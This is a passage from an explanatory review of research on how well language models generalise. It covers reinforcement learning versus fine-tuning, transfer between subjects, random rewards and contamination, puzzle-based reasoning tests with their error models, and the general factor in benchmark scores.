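| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| Little reasoning | CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| Little reasoning | MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| Little reasoning | IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
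| Little reasoning | HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |

The average gain is 176% in mathematics and 52% in the other group, so the index is 29. The fine-tuned copy had an index of −41. It improved almost as much in mathematics, but its score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether it recognises made-up claims. Huan and colleagues also found, among more than 20 published models, that those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while the fine-tuned ones often lost some.

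The evidence that fine-tuning did damage is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning brought broad gains. CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, accounts for most of the index of 29, which would be about 5 without it. Because the index uses relative gains, it also gives very heavy weight to a benchmark with a starting score of 10%.

The index is also misleading when the gain in mathematics is small, because the formula divides by that gain. Another copy, fine-tuned on shorter solutions without long reasoning, had a smaller average loss on tasks that need little reasoning, 45% against 65%. But its index was −250, compared with −41, because it gained only 18% in mathematics.

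Reinforcement learning may do less damage because the model practises on its own writing, so training does less to change how it writes about other things. Huan and colleagues found smaller changes in the word choices of models trained this way, which fits this explanation. The changes in the models' internal representations fit it less well, because on tasks that need little reasoning they were almost the same size after both kinds of training, although the scores were far apart.

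### Transfer between subjects

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about reinforcement learning. They compared 18 open models with the versions they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and subjects that need more knowledge, such as law, finance and medicine. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while eight of the 18 got worse even in their own subject.

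Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge questions. When they pooled each copy's results for the other two subjects, none had improved significantly. But pooling hid some transfer. The mathematics copy improved at programming but got worse at knowledge questions, and the knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse at other knowledge questions. When they trained a Llama model on mathematics instead, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere.

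Hu and colleagues think gains transfer when two subjects need similar reasoning. This explanation fits mathematics and programming, where each step follows from fixed rules. It less easily explains why training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, offer another possibility. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested each copy on all four. The logic problems are about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles are of 36 other types. The gains in percentage points were:

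| Trained on | MATH-500 | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that training on any kind of reasoning helped it use that knowledge. If so, much of the gain on MATH-500 reflects better use of existing knowledge rather than new mathematical ability, and a developer who saw only that score would greatly overestimate how far logic training transfers.

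Some of the apparent transfer to science may have even less to do with science. GPQA questions offer four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but the model started at about 10%, probably because it was failing to answer in the required form. After training on mathematics, it scored just under 20%, which is still worse than guessing.

Training on a second subject can also undo earlier gains. A copy trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. When Yang and colleagues then trained it on mathematics, its score fell to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and then science gave a final science score of 40.8%.

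### Random rewards and contamination

If training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the rewards may hardly need to be correct. Several research groups tested this by giving random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so almost three-quarters of that gain didn't depend on the rewards being correct. Llama models and OLMo 2, another open model, improved little or got worse. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

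Contamination is one explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the original training data for the Qwen2.5 models included widely used benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on new arithmetic problems generated by a program. Random rewards may therefore have raised the MATH-500 score by helping the model recall answers from its training data.

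Other researchers point to the training method. Random rewards should have no effect on average, because good and bad attempts are equally likely to get them. But most versions of the method clip each update, which limits how much it can change the probability of a word. Clipping can upset this balance and strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style like computer code, and strengthening that habit might improve its mathematics.

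*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and stronger models outside the Qwen family also improve with random rewards. The training data used in *Exploration vs Exploitation* is not among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so its researchers believe contamination did not affect their training. The test could still be contaminated.

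An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that a model can respond to random rewards without seeing any problem. The paper describes training OLMo 2 on meaningless strings of tokens. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem appeared above each string, the model's final accuracy was very different from that of a copy trained on the strings alone. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The training contained no questions or answers to memorise, so the instruction must have triggered behaviour that the model already had.

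These explanations can all be partly true, and *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open. A gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence of new ability unless researchers also report the gain from random rewards or test the model on new problems. This applies to the MATH results of Chen and colleagues and the MATH-500 row in the comparison of Mono and Mixed. Contamination is much less likely to explain Mono's fall from 90% to 6%, because Pang and Wang generated those equations themselves.

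### Small models and frontier models

All these experiments used open models that are small by current standards. Kordi and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and Chen and colleagues up to 7 billion, while the largest model in the survey by Hu and colleagues had 32 billion. The Mono results come from a single starting model, which Pang and Wang chose because the equations were neither too easy nor too hard for it. With the same training, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 27% on the familiar problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 training steps. Pang and Wang did not study whether either of these models also switched from derivation to guessing.

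Hu and colleagues found that within a family of models, gains in the trained subject grew faster with size than gains elsewhere, which suggests that size alone won't solve the problem. But they and most of the other researchers trained models on one subject at a time, while developers of general-purpose models use many. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science and logic together, it scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. A frontier model with broad training may therefore have fewer gaps than these experiments suggest. It is also harder to test for transfer, because outsiders seldom know which problems its developers trained it on.

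## What does failure on a harder or easier version of a problem show?

The equations on which Mono scored 6% differed from its training problems in several ways at once, which made its failures hard to interpret. Some classic puzzles avoid this difficulty because a researcher can add a disk or a block without changing the rules. A model that then fails has failed on a harder problem of the same kind.

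### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used four such puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

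| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 trips for three pairs |
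| Blocks World | Rearrange n lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves in order. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made it wrong. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

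On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the others or better, and wrote less. Long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and almost nothing with nine. Scores collapsed at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) in Checker Jumping and at three pairs (11 trips) in River Crossing.

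As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more working, then wrote less as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of space left. Putting an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The algorithm for Checker Jumping was a poor test of whether models can follow instructions, because it consists only of trying moves and backing out of dead ends. Someone who follows it by hand still has to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is a better test, since it determines every move.

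### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blames the design of the experiment. One of his objections is that a 13-disk solution, at about ten tokens per move, needs roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. But a nine-disk solution needs only about 5,000, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He argues that models cut their answers short anyway, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

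Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 1,023 moves, typically came within the first 100 or so. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, it came around move 40 or 50. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also describes a repeat of the test in which no answer reached the token limit, and concludes that the limit was not the main constraint.

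Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. They have since dropped those sizes, but they point out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only crossings that have a solution. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

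The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. That takes 197 trips, but every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the solver never has to plan ahead. This method doesn't work with a boat for three, because two pairs can't cross together. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the boat stays the same size.

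Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could recall one without understanding it. This is a fair objection to treating the program as evidence of reasoning. But a model that can write the program and fails to list the moves has trouble carrying out the method, whether it recalled the method or worked it out.

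### How small errors produce a steep fall

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the solution, it completes t moves with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% per move, the chance of completing the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
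| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate if the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. A model that solves the puzzle 90% of the time at one size would solve it about 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disk. A steep fall in the success rate therefore need not mean that the model has switched from reasoning to recall.

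The same formula shows that small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing it drops to one half. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. On a benchmark of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

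In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the puzzle tests to nine families, including Sudoku, graph colouring and the Rubik's Cube, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain size. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to collapse.

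However, Utsho and colleagues themselves give the formula pᵗ for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. Their definition of the collapse point as the place where accuracy falls fastest doesn't help to tell the two explanations apart either, because any declining curve has such a point. For a model with a constant 99.9% accuracy per move, it would be at about ten disks.

A constant error rate is too simple to describe real models. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake at around move 100 reflected an error rate of 1% per move, it should have solved the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, but it was nearly perfect. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks after getting past move 100 with ten, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake at around the same move in both puzzles. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word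 choice, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, which suggests that randomness isn't the main cause of the mistakes.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a better fit. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models a rule for using the move number to work out which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

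They propose that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier text is relevant, and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, one for the amount of noise (r) and one for the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. When there are two such directions, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

A model that follows this curve and scores 63% at one length would score 98% at half that length and 22% at twice that length. With a constant error rate, it would score 80% and 40%. When errors accumulate, accuracy therefore stays close to perfect for longer and then falls more steeply, which is closer to what Apple observed.

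The formula fitted almost all of the eight tasks Raju and Netrapalli tried, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, because the formula worked once they made the model follow a single method. Models can therefore change method as problems grow, but evidence of such a change has to come from something other than a steep curve, such as the written solutions that Pang and Wang classified.

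### One move at a time

If models fail because the answer is too long, they should do much better when they produce only one move at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made no mistakes. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. Their program rejected answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other.

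Voting makes this possible. If each answer is right with probability p, and the only competitor is a single wrong answer, the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is:

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the system has roughly a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves. Without voting, it would have almost no chance. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. They were not entirely so, since one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

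Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, so a single move is about as hard in a tall tower as in a short one. But they supplied the strategy and divided up the task themselves, so the experiment shows that a small model can carry out a plan, but not whether it can devise one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for only a few moves at a time, but they didn't use a vote on each step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled with about eight disks or more. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, likewise concludes that models need to break long tasks into parts to stay reliable.

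Apple's results still show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a long solution in one go, even when they had space to spare and had been given the method. This limit of capability matters to anyone who wants a model to carry out a long procedure unaided. But the results do not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning, because an accumulation of small errors would produce a similar collapse. They also do not establish that the models were specialised, because the failures within each puzzle came on longer and harder versions.

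The differences in performance between puzzles are more suggestive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-trip river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues think examples of larger crossings may be rare on the web, in which case the model would be specialised in familiar puzzles. However, a puzzle with fewer moves is not necessarily easier. Each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while a river crossing requires a search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how hard a puzzle is for a model to learn also depends on how many moves are available and how local their effects are.

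### Hard puzzles for 2026 models

Newer models have improved quickly on other hard puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles they attempted in each benchmark. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 puzzles of each of three types and solved 54% of the very hard Sudokus, 26% of the hard mazes and all of the hard Snowflake puzzles.

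Claude Opus 5.5 reached its maximum answer length on 14 of the 23 Sudokus it failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lost 6 and 11 Sudokus to technical errors, some after as long as 52 minutes. These scores therefore understate how many of the puzzles the models could solve with more space or a more reliable connection. We also can't infer from them how many disks the same models could handle in the Tower of Hanoi. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the hard PetriBench questions show that models no longer always score near zero on larger problems.

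### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Researchers can also change a problem without making it harder. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If the numbers change, the solver still only has to add one to the number of Alice's sisters.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026, first released in 2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues put this question to many models, using four pairs of numbers. They ran at least 30 trials for each combination of model, numbers and prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Asking it to think carefully did not remove the difference.

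Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question to test whether the models had misread the original problem or added badly. The new versions ask how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The models answered all three reliably. They could read the sentence, count Alice as a girl and do the addition, but they did not consistently combine these steps to answer the original question.

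The models failed on versions that were no harder than the ones they solved, which is strong evidence of specialisation. But the high scores need some caution, since a wrong method can give the right answer by luck. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, someone who wrongly reports the number of brothers will still give the right answer, three. A model that does well with one pair of numbers may therefore not understand that version either.

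Many of these models scored high on benchmarks with much harder problems. Early reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better than ordinary language models on the Alice questions, but their results still varied strongly between versions of a question. We would learn little from retesting today's models on the original wording, because the questions have been public since 2024. When Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions of this kind, the model went from almost no correct answers to strong results on all the variations.

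### Why easy failures are better evidence

A failure on an easy problem is better evidence of uneven ability than a failure on a hard one, because a general system with limited capability rarely fails on easy problems. To see how much better, suppose a general model's chance of solving a problem follows the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with an ability of 5 and a discrimination of 1, and a specialist solves half of the problems at every level of difficulty.

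On a problem of difficulty 1, the general model fails about 1.8% of the time and the specialist 50%, so a failure is about 28 times as likely to come from the specialist. On a problem of difficulty 8, the general model fails 95% of the time and the specialist still fails 50%, so a failure is nearly twice as likely to come from the general model. If the specialist were also bad at hard problems, as most real systems are, failure on a hard problem would hardly distinguish the two.

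This argument depends on the tester ranking difficulty correctly. A single failure may also be only a slip, a badly formatted answer or a mistake in the answer key. Repeated trials help rule out slips. GPT-4 had 60 attempts at each version of the Alice question, so chance can't explain why it almost always failed one version and almost always solved another.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) reports that models had improved at hard items without becoming reliable at easy ones. Agent C, which solved only the harder half of its test, is an extreme example of the same problem. The paper tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its error rates don't apply to current ones.

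For *Wrong and More Confident*, a single-author preprint, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding an irrelevant passage, usually about 37 words long. The passage did not change the answer or the calculation. Across 38 models and more than 45,000 responses, the added passages lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. All but one of the models did worse, and models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as those that can't.

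The drop was largest on problems that the models had rated as easy. This pattern fits with uneven ability, but it may partly be a floor effect, because a model that fails most hard problems has few correct answers to lose. The two versions also may not be equally hard, since deciding what to ignore is part of solving a problem, and an irrelevant passage may mislead economics students too. Human results on both versions would help show whether the passage makes the problems harder for everyone or exposes a weakness particular to language models.

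## If one factor explains most benchmark scores, is one benchmark enough?

Although a single model may fail on problems no harder than those it solves, language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If this pattern were strong enough, a tester could run one good benchmark and predict the rest. A high score in mathematics would then be reasonable evidence of ability in programming or science.

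### How much benchmark scores have in common

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI found that this number predicts a model's scores on the individual benchmarks well. The first principal component accounted for about half the variation between models. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, with the twelve largest ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4.

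Other studies have found that a general factor explains an even larger share of the variation between models. (A factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers estimate from how scores rise and fall together.) In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) report a share of 66%, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks.

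These percentages depend on which models and tests the researchers chose, and on how hard the questions were. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for 23 cybersecurity tasks, but from only ten models, and a few very weak or very strong models can dominate such a small group. Ilić and Gignac warn that their tests were rather alike, which may have inflated their figure, so they did not call the factor general intelligence. In PetriBench, the shared component shrank from 92% to 79% as the questions got harder. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

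### How well one benchmark predicts another

Suppose scores on two benchmarks each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. Once a tester knows a model's score on one, the standard deviation of its likely scores on the other shrinks to √(1 − r²) times its original value.

| Correlation between benchmarks | Remaining spread |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.82 | 57% |
| 0.965 | 26% |

Suppose models average 50% on the second benchmark, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the correlation is 0.82, a model two standard deviations above average on the first benchmark should score about 75% on the second, but anything from 58% to 91% would be unsurprising. A prediction with that range can separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is too imprecise to rank two strong models.

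Epoch AI's figure of one half implies that a single test predicts other scores less well. If every pair of benchmarks in a large set were equally correlated and the first component explained half the variation, the correlation between any two would be about 0.5. A score on one would then narrow the range of likely scores on another by only 13%. An index does better because it averages out the peculiarities of dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI's results therefore support using a combined index much more than relying on one test.

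### Claudiness

Epoch AI also found a second component, barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts on its own, such as operating a computer or building a factory in the video game Factorio, and negative weights to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may not follow this pattern.

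Epoch AI offers two explanations for the much larger general component. A single underlying ability may govern performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Or models may have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look almost the same either way.

Claudiness is slight evidence that abilities are separate. Anthropic concentrated on programming tasks that models carry out on their own, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such data could still improve other abilities. A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the training data, but outsiders seldom know what that data contains.

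If the abilities are separate, a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on the others only while developers keep improving all the abilities. A developer who concentrated on one benchmark could raise that score without changing the others.

### Ability across kinds of task

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) examined individual models more directly. Its benchmark has 820 problems that experts wrote from scratch and kept private until after the tests, so none of the models could have trained on them. In one problem, the model is given a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead, and must identify the building that hosted the meeting the letter describes. The model has to detect the inconsistency, since ZIP codes did not exist until 1963.

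Patel and colleagues used item response theory to estimate the ability of 53 configurations, nearly all of them a model at a particular reasoning setting. They then estimated ability separately for different kinds of problem. A configuration's ability on one kind was usually within a few tenths of a unit of its overall ability, while the whole leaderboard spanned about three units. Exceptions included Meta's Muse Spark, which was stronger on spatial and intuitive problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was stronger on puzzles.

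The even results are weaker evidence of generality than they seem. Patel and colleagues attribute them to the design of the problems. A typical problem needs several skills at once, so problems with different labels may test much the same mix. If every question in an exam required both algebra and geometry, a student who was weak at geometry would do badly throughout, and grouping the questions by topic would not reveal why. GIM therefore shows that the models' abilities were stable across its categories, but gives less evidence about how evenly they perform on separate skills.

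### A general pattern and an individual exception

A factor describes a group of models, so it can be strong even if one model in the group is extremely specialised. Suppose 99 models score 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 99% in algebra, and each gets the same score in geometry. A hundredth model scores 95% in algebra and 5% in geometry. Across all 100 models, the two scores correlate at 0.95, and the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variation. Using this correlation to predict the hundredth model's geometry score from its algebra score would give about 92%.

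The prediction works for the other 99 models because they resemble the group. A tester can't identify the exception from the algebra score alone. To rule out an exception, the tester needs either a geometry test or a reason to think that the developer built the model much like the others.

The usual data sets leave out many of the systems most likely to be exceptions. Epoch AI included only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks. The small ARC-AGI networks could not have qualified, because they can't take most benchmark questions as input.

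Language models may also not form a population in the statistical sense. Kearns notes that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests, and that the models on the market change quickly. Many models on public leaderboards are also copies or close variants of each other. A correlation among last year's open models may therefore be a poor guide to a new commercial model, particularly if its developer used a different training method.

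### MMLU and the choice of the best models

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Researchers usually report a single overall score. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyse the answers of 1,000 open models and claim that this score mainly measures recall of facts rather than reasoning. They also warn that picking the top 50 models by overall score misses about 22% of the best models for science and mathematics.

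Their own results give good reason to use the overall score. When they estimated one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for all other subjects, the two correlated at 0.965. The correlation is reliably below 1, and a statistical model with two abilities predicted hidden answers better than one with a single ability. But for 83.5% of the language models, the two abilities differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. A few differed much more, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in STEM than in other subjects.

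The claim about recall depends on nine features of each question's wording, such as how rare its words are and how many reasoning steps it seems to require. Together, these features explain only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. On held-out questions, the subject alone explained 13.5%, about four times as much as the nine features.

If STEM questions depended more on reasoning and the others more on recall, a longer chain of reasoning should add more difficulty in STEM. The estimated effect of a longer chain was almost identical in the two groups, at 0.060 and 0.062. Of the nine comparisons, only the one for the share of names (of people or places, for example) remained significant after every statistical correction. A higher share of names made STEM questions harder and had no effect on the others. When Paquin and Jain tested all nine comparisons together by their strictest method, the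 p-value was 0.060, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

MMLU may still depend mainly on recall. Paquin and Jain cite earlier research in which having models write out their reasoning did not improve MMLU scores, and sometimes lowered them, but greatly improved scores on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. This finding supports the claim better than the nine features do.

Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best in STEM. But MMLU has only 3,153 STEM questions, and a ranking based on fewer questions is less precise. When Paquin and Jain drew the same number of questions at random from the whole benchmark, 14.4% of the top 50 changed, and when they drew whole subjects at random, 22.4% changed. Choosing STEM therefore changed the list no more than choosing a random group of subjects of that size.

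Someone who needs a model for STEM work should still look at the STEM scores, because the ranking varies by subject. But a count of displaced models doesn't show how much worse they are than the ones that replaced them. Paquin and Jain found that near-identical models, with overall scores within 0.1% of each other, could differ by up to 23 places in STEM rank. Some of the 11 models may have lost their places by small margins.

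### Reasoning and safety

The number of factors also depends on which benchmarks researchers include. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, analyses 100 open models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. It uses a form of item response theory that treats each model as having several abilities and estimates how strongly each question depends on each of them.

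Ten of the benchmarks came from a set of safety tests and six tested general reasoning, but Ai2 did not tell the program which were which. The program found two main dimensions that matched this division, and found them again when Ai2 repeated the analysis. The correlations between some of the benchmarks and the two dimensions were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
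| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety scale happens to run backwards, so models that did well on HarmBench have low values on it. A model's GPQA score predicts its MMLU-Pro score well but is almost no help in predicting whether it refuses harmful requests. An analysis of only the six reasoning benchmarks could not have shown this.

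A benchmark's name also doesn't reliably indicate which ability it measures. BBQ is usually classed as a safety test, but its scores correlate with general reasoning ability. To answer its question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model has to avoid stereotypes about age and keep track of who did what. A low score may therefore reflect poor comprehension instead of bias.

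Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks might produce different dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier. Its results also support using shorter tests. The most informative 10% of questions gave nearly the same results for the models' abilities as the full set. But Ai2 chose those questions from all 16 benchmarks, so they still covered both dimensions.

### Is the general factor just model size?

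Larger models tend to be better at most tasks, so a general factor may partly reflect model size. Kearns tested this with 4,395 open models and 19 BBH reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains.

Kearns then compared an ordinary factor analysis with his own "structured capabilities" model. His model uses size to help predict each ability, and it replaces each score B with

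log[(B − c)/(1 − B)]

where c is the score that a model would get by guessing. Percentages bunch together near the top of a test, and this conversion spreads them out. On a test where guessing earns nothing, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for almost twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on problems that require keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

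His results don't support such a strong conclusion. When he converted the scores but left size out, the three shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the conversion must have split the factor, not the information about size. All three new factors also rise with model size, so models that are strong on one will tend to be strong on the others, and a broader general factor could still underlie all three.

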